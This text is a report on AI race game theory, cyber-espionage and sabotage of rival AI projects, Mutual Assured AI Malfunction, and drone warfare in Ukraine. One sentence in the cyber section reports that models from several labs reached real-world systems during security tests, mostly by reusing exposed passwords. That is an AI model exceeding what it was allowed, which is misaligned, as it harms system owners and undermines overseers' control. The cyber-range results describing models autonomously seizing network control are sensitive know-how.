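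Which outcome the states reach depends on how much they trust each other, and the game shows how much trust they need. At p = 0.3, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 per cent likely to do so. At p = 0.5, that threshold falls to 29 per cent. The threshold also depends on the value of being left behind, as Jervis would expect. If that value were −100, as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold at p = 0.3 would rise from 64 to 84 per cent. If a resilient state could still get 30 after losing the race, it would fall to 41 per cent.

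These results depend on the numbers. If mutual restraint were worth only 40, both states would prefer a shared race to a shared pause whenever p was below about 0.07, and there would be no dilemma. The two governments may also disagree about p. If one thinks it is 0.1 and the other 0.3, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race because it expects this. Both will hold back only if each believes p is above the threshold and knows that the other does too.

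*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the threshold. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured from mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk p exceeds 1/(1 + k). In the example above, winning is 40 better than restraint and catastrophe is 160 worse, so k is 4 and the threshold is 20 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if k is 9, and to 1 per cent if k is 99. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also consider the race a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. That is probably right for a government that takes human extinction seriously, but a government that thinks loss of control is science fiction is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is wrong about the risk.

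### What published models add

The published model closest to this game comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. If x is the chance that a country developing at normal speed still beats an accelerating rival, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

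(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, a state that accelerates alone has an expected gain of 24. A shared loss of 20 then creates a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 30 makes cooperation stable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Cooperation should therefore get harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that the risks of misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation in a race.

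#### Information and the number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) assumes that a race is already under way and models how much safety the teams give up to win. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. The teams' enmity, from 0 to 1, measures how much they mind losing to one another. At 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

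In the model, knowledge can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, there is no risk of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas an ignorant leader has less reason to. With five teams that know everything, the risk rises to 67 per cent. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

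In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state with a better score is only more likely to win. They call a race "decisive" if small advantages have a large effect on the odds. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Unless a race is highly decisive, it is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, because some states discover that they are too far behind to win and stop cutting safety.

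The historical examples are suggestive but few. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the United States, believing itself far behind, quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The missile case fits awkwardly with a theory of qualitative races, since much of it concerned the number of missiles.

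*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is far behind will wait to use a risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. In a more hostile rivalry, such a state may gamble on an unsafe system to overtake the leader.

#### When self-interest favours holding back

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. The result depends on the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, the damage an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build one.

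These values determine which of four outcomes occurs. Both states may race, both may pause whatever the other does, or they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each state pauses regardless of its rival only when catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from cutting corners when luck largely decides the winner.

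The word "moratorium" is misleading because, when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins and builds a safe superintelligence. The model therefore supports a slow, careful race better than it supports a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but one of their main examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump had already revoked. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

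The newest model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the more capable company's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

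Their high-risk case does not occur in the worked game above, where racing is always the best answer to a rival that races. In that game, a single racer brings the whole risk, so holding back alone does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer. Whether a real state can reduce the risk by slowing down alone matters more than the exact payoffs. This is more plausible for a state well ahead of its rivals than for one of several close competitors.

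Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can make pacing harder to sustain. If companies hide their latest models for long enough, one of them can build a large lead before the other notices. This is compatible with the findings of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models concern different kinds of information. Learning how capable a rival is can make a race more reckless, while learning that it has broken an agreement helps to prevent a race. A good inspection system would therefore show whether a state was keeping the agreement while revealing as little as possible about how good its AI was.

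### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Most of these models take a government's beliefs about its rival as given. In his March 2025 essay, Leicht considers how people who predict securitisation might change those beliefs and so help bring it about. When prominent figures say the security services will soon take charge of AI, other people adjust their proposals to fit, and the debate moves from whether to securitise AI to how to do it. Researchers write about security, funders pay for that work and officials receive plans for managing a takeover that nobody has yet decided on.

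Some of those making the prediction also stand to gain from it. Established AI companies could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors could win long-lasting contracts. Safety advocates might persuade Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product to control a strategic weapon. Leicht accepts that many of these people are sincerely worried, but thinks their incentives are a reason to examine the prediction more carefully.

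The worked game shows when such a prophecy could be self-fulfilling. At p = 0.3, a government that is 70 per cent sure of its rival's restraint should hold back. If confident talk of an inevitable race lowers its confidence to 60 per cent, the government should race, even though nothing else has changed. Below p = 0.2 the talk makes no difference, because racing is the better choice however sure the government is of its rival's restraint. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest if the race is a stag hunt, and those who call it a prisoner's dilemma can reasonably reply that they are only describing it.

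Leicht also pointed to obstacles. Private investors were already paying for American AI, so the government had little need to, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted it to stay out. The Pentagon had not hired leading researchers or bought huge numbers of chips, and Beijing was treating its AI companies much as it treated its car makers. The claim that Washington was holding back stopped being true after its measures against Anthropic in March and June 2026. But a specific security scare appears to have prompted the June order, so that order is weak evidence that predictions of securitisation were the cause.

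## Cyber-conflict and the sabotage of rival AI projects

A government that believes it is in a race can use hacking to speed up its own work or slow its rival down. Reading a laboratory's email has a different aim from ruining its training run, and the laboratory's government would respond differently to each, though people often call both "cyberattacks".

### Four kinds of cyber act

| Act | What counts as success | How visible it is | How international law treats it |
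|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning a rival's plans, progress or weaknesses | Often invisible for years | No general ban in peacetime |
| Theft of weights or methods | Being able to run or rebuild the rival's model | A large file transfer may leave traces, a memorised idea leaves none | No general ban, only political promises about commercial theft |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Stopping power, communications or other services | Obvious at once, though the culprit may not be | Unlawful intervention or use of force, if serious enough |
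| Sabotage of AI development | Making a rival's AI late, weaker or unreliable | Anything from a puzzling fault to a burning building | Unsettled if nothing physical breaks |

Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that hackers funded by the Chinese government had been getting into highly sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years before the authorities seized their tools. Known cases include only the spying that was eventually discovered, so they are a poor guide to how much spying succeeds. The problem continued after the seizure, and in October 2026 the FBI, NSA (2026) and other agencies issued an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government who were after sensitive data. The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the main American agency for electronic spying.

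Theft may not require hacking. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files on its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. An American jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it almost immediately but doesn't learn how to build the next one. Stealing the training methods doesn't provide a working model, but the thief may be able to use them to train several.

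The same attack can be disruption or sabotage, depending on its aim. Shutting down a power plant is disruption of infrastructure if the aim is to hurt a country, and sabotage of AI development if the aim is to stop a data centre from training a model. In the "Arms Race" scenario, the American attack on the Chinese project's power supply is meant as sabotage, but it could cut power to a hospital on the same grid just as an attack on infrastructure would.

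### The law on each

No treaty bans spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber-espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method a state uses may be. Almost every country makes spying a crime under its own law, so a captured agent can go to prison even if the agent's government has broken no international rule.

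Stealing model weights falls mostly under the same permissive rule. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its own companies a commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover theft for national security. Once both governments treat a model as a strategic asset, either can describe copying it as ordinary intelligence work, so securitisation weakens the little protection that AI companies had.

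The law is stricter about damage. The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force, and lawyers commonly judge a cyber operation by whether its effects resemble those of a physical attack. The usual example is Stuxnet, software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. The first Tallinn Manual treats it as a use of force, but its experts disagreed over whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence.

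Sabotage of a training run might lose a company two months of work and a fortune in computing time without any visible damage, and states disagree about whether this alone violates international law. France holds that intruding into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that current international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. On the British view, the victim state would have to show something more, such as coercion over a matter that is its own to decide, as well as identify who was responsible.

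### What AI has changed

Until recently, a difficult intrusion required a team of skilled people. The best public evidence of how far AI can replace them comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Even a 30 per cent chance is useful to an attacker who can try again, because five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time if nobody noticed the failures.

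AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, system management and research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped to review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, because its purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether models could discover a route for themselves. AISI gave each model one goal, to gain administrative control of the research part, and no further guidance.

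AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
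| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With only twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would still be very good for an attacker. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. It also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

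A real AI company would be a harder target in some ways. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI acknowledged that it had switched off the models' safeguards and left the network without a security team to detect and respond to intruders. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also acknowledged that the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

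The goal matters most for the rivalry between states. Control of a research network is close to what a spy wants and a large step towards stealing what the network holds. Copying a huge file of weights past alert defenders is a further step, and spoiling a training run so subtly that nobody suspects anything is harder still. Zero Energy tested neither, so it is strong evidence about AI's use in espionage but much weaker evidence about its use in sabotage.

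Tests on real software also found a big improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed more than 60 per cent of them. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI considers its results consistent with it.

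On November 24, 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency saw no new capability in their tools. AI had made their attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. This fits the prediction in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make hostile groups more efficient without changing what they want.

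The gap between the test and these attacks may not last. Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so anyone with enough chips could be running a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra during 2027. A government with access to unreleased models could have one sooner.

### Mythos and the intelligence agencies

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model, which was never put on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Restricting a model in this way gives defenders a head start, but it also lets a private company decide which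 countries' banks and power companies get that head start.

*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official who said that the model had found vulnerabilities in an authorised exercise. The head of the NSA reportedly went further and said that it had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) puts it. The two accounts differ on an important point, since a model can find a flaw without breaking in, but intelligence chiefs rarely exaggerate the weakness of their own networks in public.

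Reports that the NSA has used Mythos against China need more caution. They all derive from a Financial Times article of June 2026, which said that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk only three months earlier. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* goes on to name China and Iran as the targets, but the article says only that Mythos *could* be used to break into networks there. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in live operations. Neither Anthropic nor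 the NSA had confirmed the arrangement when these articles appeared.

Even an unconfirmed report can worsen the security dilemma, because Chinese officials have to plan for the possibility that it is true. They had further reason to do so when the NSA reportedly began planning new organisations for China and for AI. Global Times' *NSA's reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward 'systemic competition'* (2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who warned that American cyber-infiltration could steadily erode trust between the two countries. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the article shows how China wants readers to see the matter. American accounts of Chinese hacking also come largely from officials.

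### Accusations of copying

American complaints about copied models mostly concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and requires no break-in. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers.

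DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models. Its researchers wrote in a 2025 *Nature* article that their web data contained text from those models, but that they had not set out to include it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. A Chinese model that identifies itself as ChatGPT may have been trained on output taken directly from OpenAI's system or on one of the many web pages that quote it. The records that would prove a campaign of fake accounts are held by the company making the accusation, which is also DeepSeek's competitor.

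There is less basis for accusing American companies of stealing Chinese models, because leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models and usually permit others to build on them. Chinese officials have complained instead about intrusion and the dangers of American models.

Distillation is also not clearly theft. The copier breaks the seller's terms of use and perhaps the law of the seller's country, but nobody enters a private network or takes the weights. A government that calls it theft of a strategic asset is calling for a stronger response than a breach of contract would normally justify. Sabotage would be an act of conflict in response to a commercial wrong.

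### Whether attack or defence gains more

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that defenders have made good use of it. By November 2026, big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

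Defenders can get faster and still become more vulnerable if attackers speed up more. Suppose a company takes 20 days to install a fix, and attackers take 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is safe with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the company's time to 10 days and the attackers' time to 1 day, the company is exposed for 9 days.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders can't use AI as freely. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's AI agent can break things by accident and do the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's agent might take down the network it is supposed to protect. Companies therefore want people to approve what their agents do, which takes time.

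The record up to December 2026 gives this view some support. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of fixes and no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise since September. Victims often need weeks to discover and report an intrusion, so both statements may have been accurate when made.

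Defence could catch up over several years. Old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and developers can remove them permanently. But this helps only if new software is more secure, and companies are writing a great deal of it. Theft also favours the attacker more than sabotage does. A thief has to succeed only once, and fixing the flaw later doesn't recover the stolen weights. After sabotage, developers can restart from the last good copy of the model, because they save copies throughout training. A saboteur therefore has to keep getting in, or do damage that nobody notices until the saved copies are spoiled too.

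### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence before anyone else would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI, and could dominate all other states if it kept control. Other states cannot accept either result, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. Since every government can foresee this, none should try.

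They consider this the superpowers' situation already, with no treaty required. A state that wanted to stop a rival could climb a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, communications and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly make the training go badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
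4. Physical attacks on the same targets, with missiles or, as later wars have made easier to imagine, drones.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Their example of the ladder puts stealing model weights on the same step as covert sabotage. Theft is an awkward fit there because it gives the thief a copy without stopping the victim's project, so it only narrows the gap between the two competitors.

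MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a rival from finishing a project. It is closer to the American plans of the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as evidence that leaders consider such measures. The United States never carried out those plans, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

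MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, stop it and keep the resulting conflict limited. Barnett and Scher discuss a very similar world, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They rate the risk of losing control of AI in this world as medium, lower than in a US national project, because fear of sabotage would slow everyone down. But they rate the risk of war as high and are unsure whether such a world would be stable.

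#### Seeing a dangerous project

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn much of what satellites can't show, since most AI companies have weak security against a determined state. Barnett and Scher accept that AI projects are probably highly visible at present, but object that this depends on how developers train AI today, and that nobody can predict how long it will last.

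They also point out that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough to let rival governments in. AI makes this harder. If a model can break into a well-defended network for $168, criminals can afford nearly the same attack as a state. A company that secures itself against criminals may also shut out the foreign spies MAIM depends on.

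*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections as an answer to the visibility problem. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand them, so it need not rely on spying alone. Inspectors could use AI to examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was keeping within agreed limits. Hendrycks and colleagues call such inspections speculative. Inspections would also move MAIM somewhat away from its starting point, since a regime with agreed limits and foreign inspectors closely resembles arms control.

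#### Stopping it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state could protect a large project completely. Above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

Damaging a project is easier than stopping it, however. Suppose a project needs *W* months of undisturbed work, suffers *r* successful attacks a month and loses *d* months of work each time. It will then take

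t = W / (1 − r·d)

months to finish, provided that r·d is less than 1. For a project that needs 12 months and loses one month to each attack, as in "Arms Race", an attack every four months stretches the schedule to 16 months. An attack every two months stretches it to 24. Only a successful attack every month would stop it altogether, and each attack shows the victim a hole to close.

A physical strike that set a project back a year would need repeating only once a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, because states could get better at cyberattacks on AI projects. That may be true while security is poor, but if defences improve, a state determined to stop its rival may find that only more escalatory measures, such as physical strikes, still work. Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent for cyber-sabotage. By the usual estimate it destroyed about a thousand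 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

A delay might still be enough, because an extra four months could let a rival catch up or give both governments time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff as temporary, a period in which states would have reasons to accept more transparency. On this reading, MAIM gains time but needs something else to follow it.

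#### Keeping the conflict limited

To keep conflict from spiralling, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. Leaving data centres exposed follows the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour cyberattacks over physical attacks because some cyberattacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic damage.

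Making the escalation ladder clear conflicts with keeping sabotage hard to detect. Deterrence requires a rival to know that certain actions will lead to sabotage, while covert sabotage works best if the rival blames bad luck. A government could try to do both by publicising its general readiness to sabotage and keeping each operation secret. But training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a rival that expects sabotage will suspect it when they do.

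Suppose an ordinary run has a 20 per cent chance of failing and a sabotaged run an 80 per cent chance. If a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has sabotaged a particular run, a failure should raise that estimate to about 17 per cent. If the rival has announced that it is ready to attack and the government starts from 30 per cent, the same failure should raise the estimate to 63 per cent, and the government might then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

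AI itself could cause such a misunderstanding. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. If one of those systems had belonged to a rival country's AI project, that country's government would have had little reason to believe the intrusion was an accident.

International law does not support the upper steps of escalation, such as publicly threatening to bomb a foreign data centre. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, and training even a dangerous model is not an armed attack. A government that made such a threat would have to argue that it was acting in self-defence against something that might never happen. Most states have been reluctant to accept that argument even for nuclear programmes.

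### A hidden project

The hardest case for MAIM is a project without an obvious building to watch or attack. For example, 200 researchers might use chips spread across a dozen commercial data centres that are in several countries and also serve ordinary customers. If most of their progress came from better algorithms, their use of chips and electricity would grow slowly.

Satellites would be of little use against this project. A rival could look for indirect signs, such as well-known researchers who stop publishing, or it could spy on the staff. Hendrycks and colleagues say their proposed inspections could help "in the far future", when AI development might need fewer resources and less centralisation. That future may be closer than they assumed in 2025, since developers can already train a model across several sites.

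Stopping the project would be harder still. Destroying one data centre would remove about a twelfth of the project's computing power. The algorithms would survive in copies and in the researchers' heads, so *d* in the formula would be small. Physical attacks would also cut off ordinary customers and might hit countries that had no part in the rivalry. Killing or abducting the researchers is the only attack that would seriously hurt the project, but it would be far graver than spoiling a training run.

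The project could not hide everything, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the most dangerous kind of progress to come from AI that does AI research. They give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, which would take a lot of computing power. But companies also run many copies of a model to serve customers, using similar chips in the same buildings. A rival could count the chips and still not know whether they were being used to answer the public's questions or to design the next model.

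MAIM therefore puts the most pressure on large, visible projects, which are also the easiest to inspect, and gives developers an incentive to do without them. A government that took the threat seriously might spread out its chips, hide its best researchers and look for algorithms that need less computing power. If these measures worked, they would make its project harder for a rival to sabotage, but also harder for anyone to check for safety.

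## Drone warfare

Outsiders can observe drones far more easily than a hidden AI project. Factories make them by the million, soldiers film their attacks, and anyone can examine the wreckage. Drones are also cheap enough for almost any army, and they have transformed the war in Ukraine. Writers therefore tend to choose them as an example of military AI competition. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, imagines a swarm that steers around jamming and hits five container ships in Rotterdam, and the police can only guess who sent it.

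The example can mislead, because a drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board and may contain no AI. The role of AI depends on which decisions people hand over to software.

### From remote control to swarms

A pilot steers a remotely controlled drone by watching video from its camera. Small drones that pilots fly this way, often through goggles, are called first-person-view drones, or FPVs. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and image-recognition software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails.

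With autonomous target selection, a person sets only the area and the kind of target, and software then searches, chooses and attacks without further human approval. In a swarm, several drones share information and divide the work among themselves, so one person can direct them all. A swarm may still need human approval before it attacks. Drones that each follow their own programmed route are not a swarm, even if hundreds fly on the same night.

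| Kind of autonomy | What a person decides | Effect of jamming the pilot's radio link | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Everything | The pilot loses the drone | Standard in Ukraine |
| Terminal guidance | Which target to hit | Little, once the pilot has marked the target | In combat use |
| Autonomous target selection | The area and type of target | Little | A few cases, no wide use |
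| Swarming | The task, and sometimes each attack | Depends on how the drones communicate | Small groups in combat, large ones in trials |

The evidence for autonomous target selection comes mainly from campaigners. In November 2026 they said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not spread widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used the company Swarmer's swarm software in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones.

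The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Some weapons have met that definition for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Radars are easy to recognise by their signals, and few belong to civilians. It is much harder for software to tell a soldier from a farmer, or a fighting soldier from a surrendering one.

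Terminal guidance can also become target selection. For example, if a pilot marks a truck for attack and the drone loses sight of it behind some trees, the software may lock on to another truck that the pilot never approved as a target.

### The record in Ukraine

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones of all kinds a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). That month's forecast for FPVs alone was 6 to 7 million for the year, according to *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026). In late November, the commentator Firsov estimated the figure at 8 or 9 million in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

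Ukraine's defence ministry said its procurement agency's drone orders had risen 5.5-fold from a year earlier and deliveries almost 3.7-fold, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. These figures cover one agency's orders and deliveries, not national production as the headline suggests. Russia has also rapidly increased its drone launches. In 2025 it launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones, which are larger than FPVs and can fly hundreds of kilometres, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*.

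Estimates of the damage vary partly because they measure different things. The French Institute of International Relations found that drones' share of losses rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to about 80 per cent in 2025, according to The Public's *Reuters analytics*. In January 2026 a Latvian intelligence service attributed 70 to 80 per cent of the dead and injured on both sides to drones, as AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports. An Australian Army Research Centre survey covering 2024 to 2026 attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones. The highest figure, over 95 per cent, comes from Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov in September 2026. He was counting strikes, as Thomas (2026) makes clear in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. One strike may injure nobody or kill several people, so his figure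 doesn't contradict the others.

*Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gives the most precise count. It reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian troops between January 1 and October 25, 2026, or about 1,000 a day. Soldiers record every hit on video in DELTA, a battlefield information system, and Brave1, a government technology body, verifies it. Video is better evidence than a commander's estimate, but verified hits earn units points they can exchange for more drones, so units have a reason to claim as many hits as possible. Video may also not show whether a soldier was already wounded.

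If Firsov's estimate is right, Ukraine made 20 to 25 FPVs for every casualty in the ministry's count. This ratio is only a rough measure of efficiency, because many FPVs are used against vehicles or remain in storage, and other types of drone also cause casualties.

Drones have made it difficult to move in the open. A Ukrainian tank commander said in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that tank duels had become almost impossible. RBC-Ukraine reported that Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, until the number of drones forced a change. The Latvian service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia's advance had largely stalled in 2026, which fits that conclusion.

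### Jamming and automated guidance

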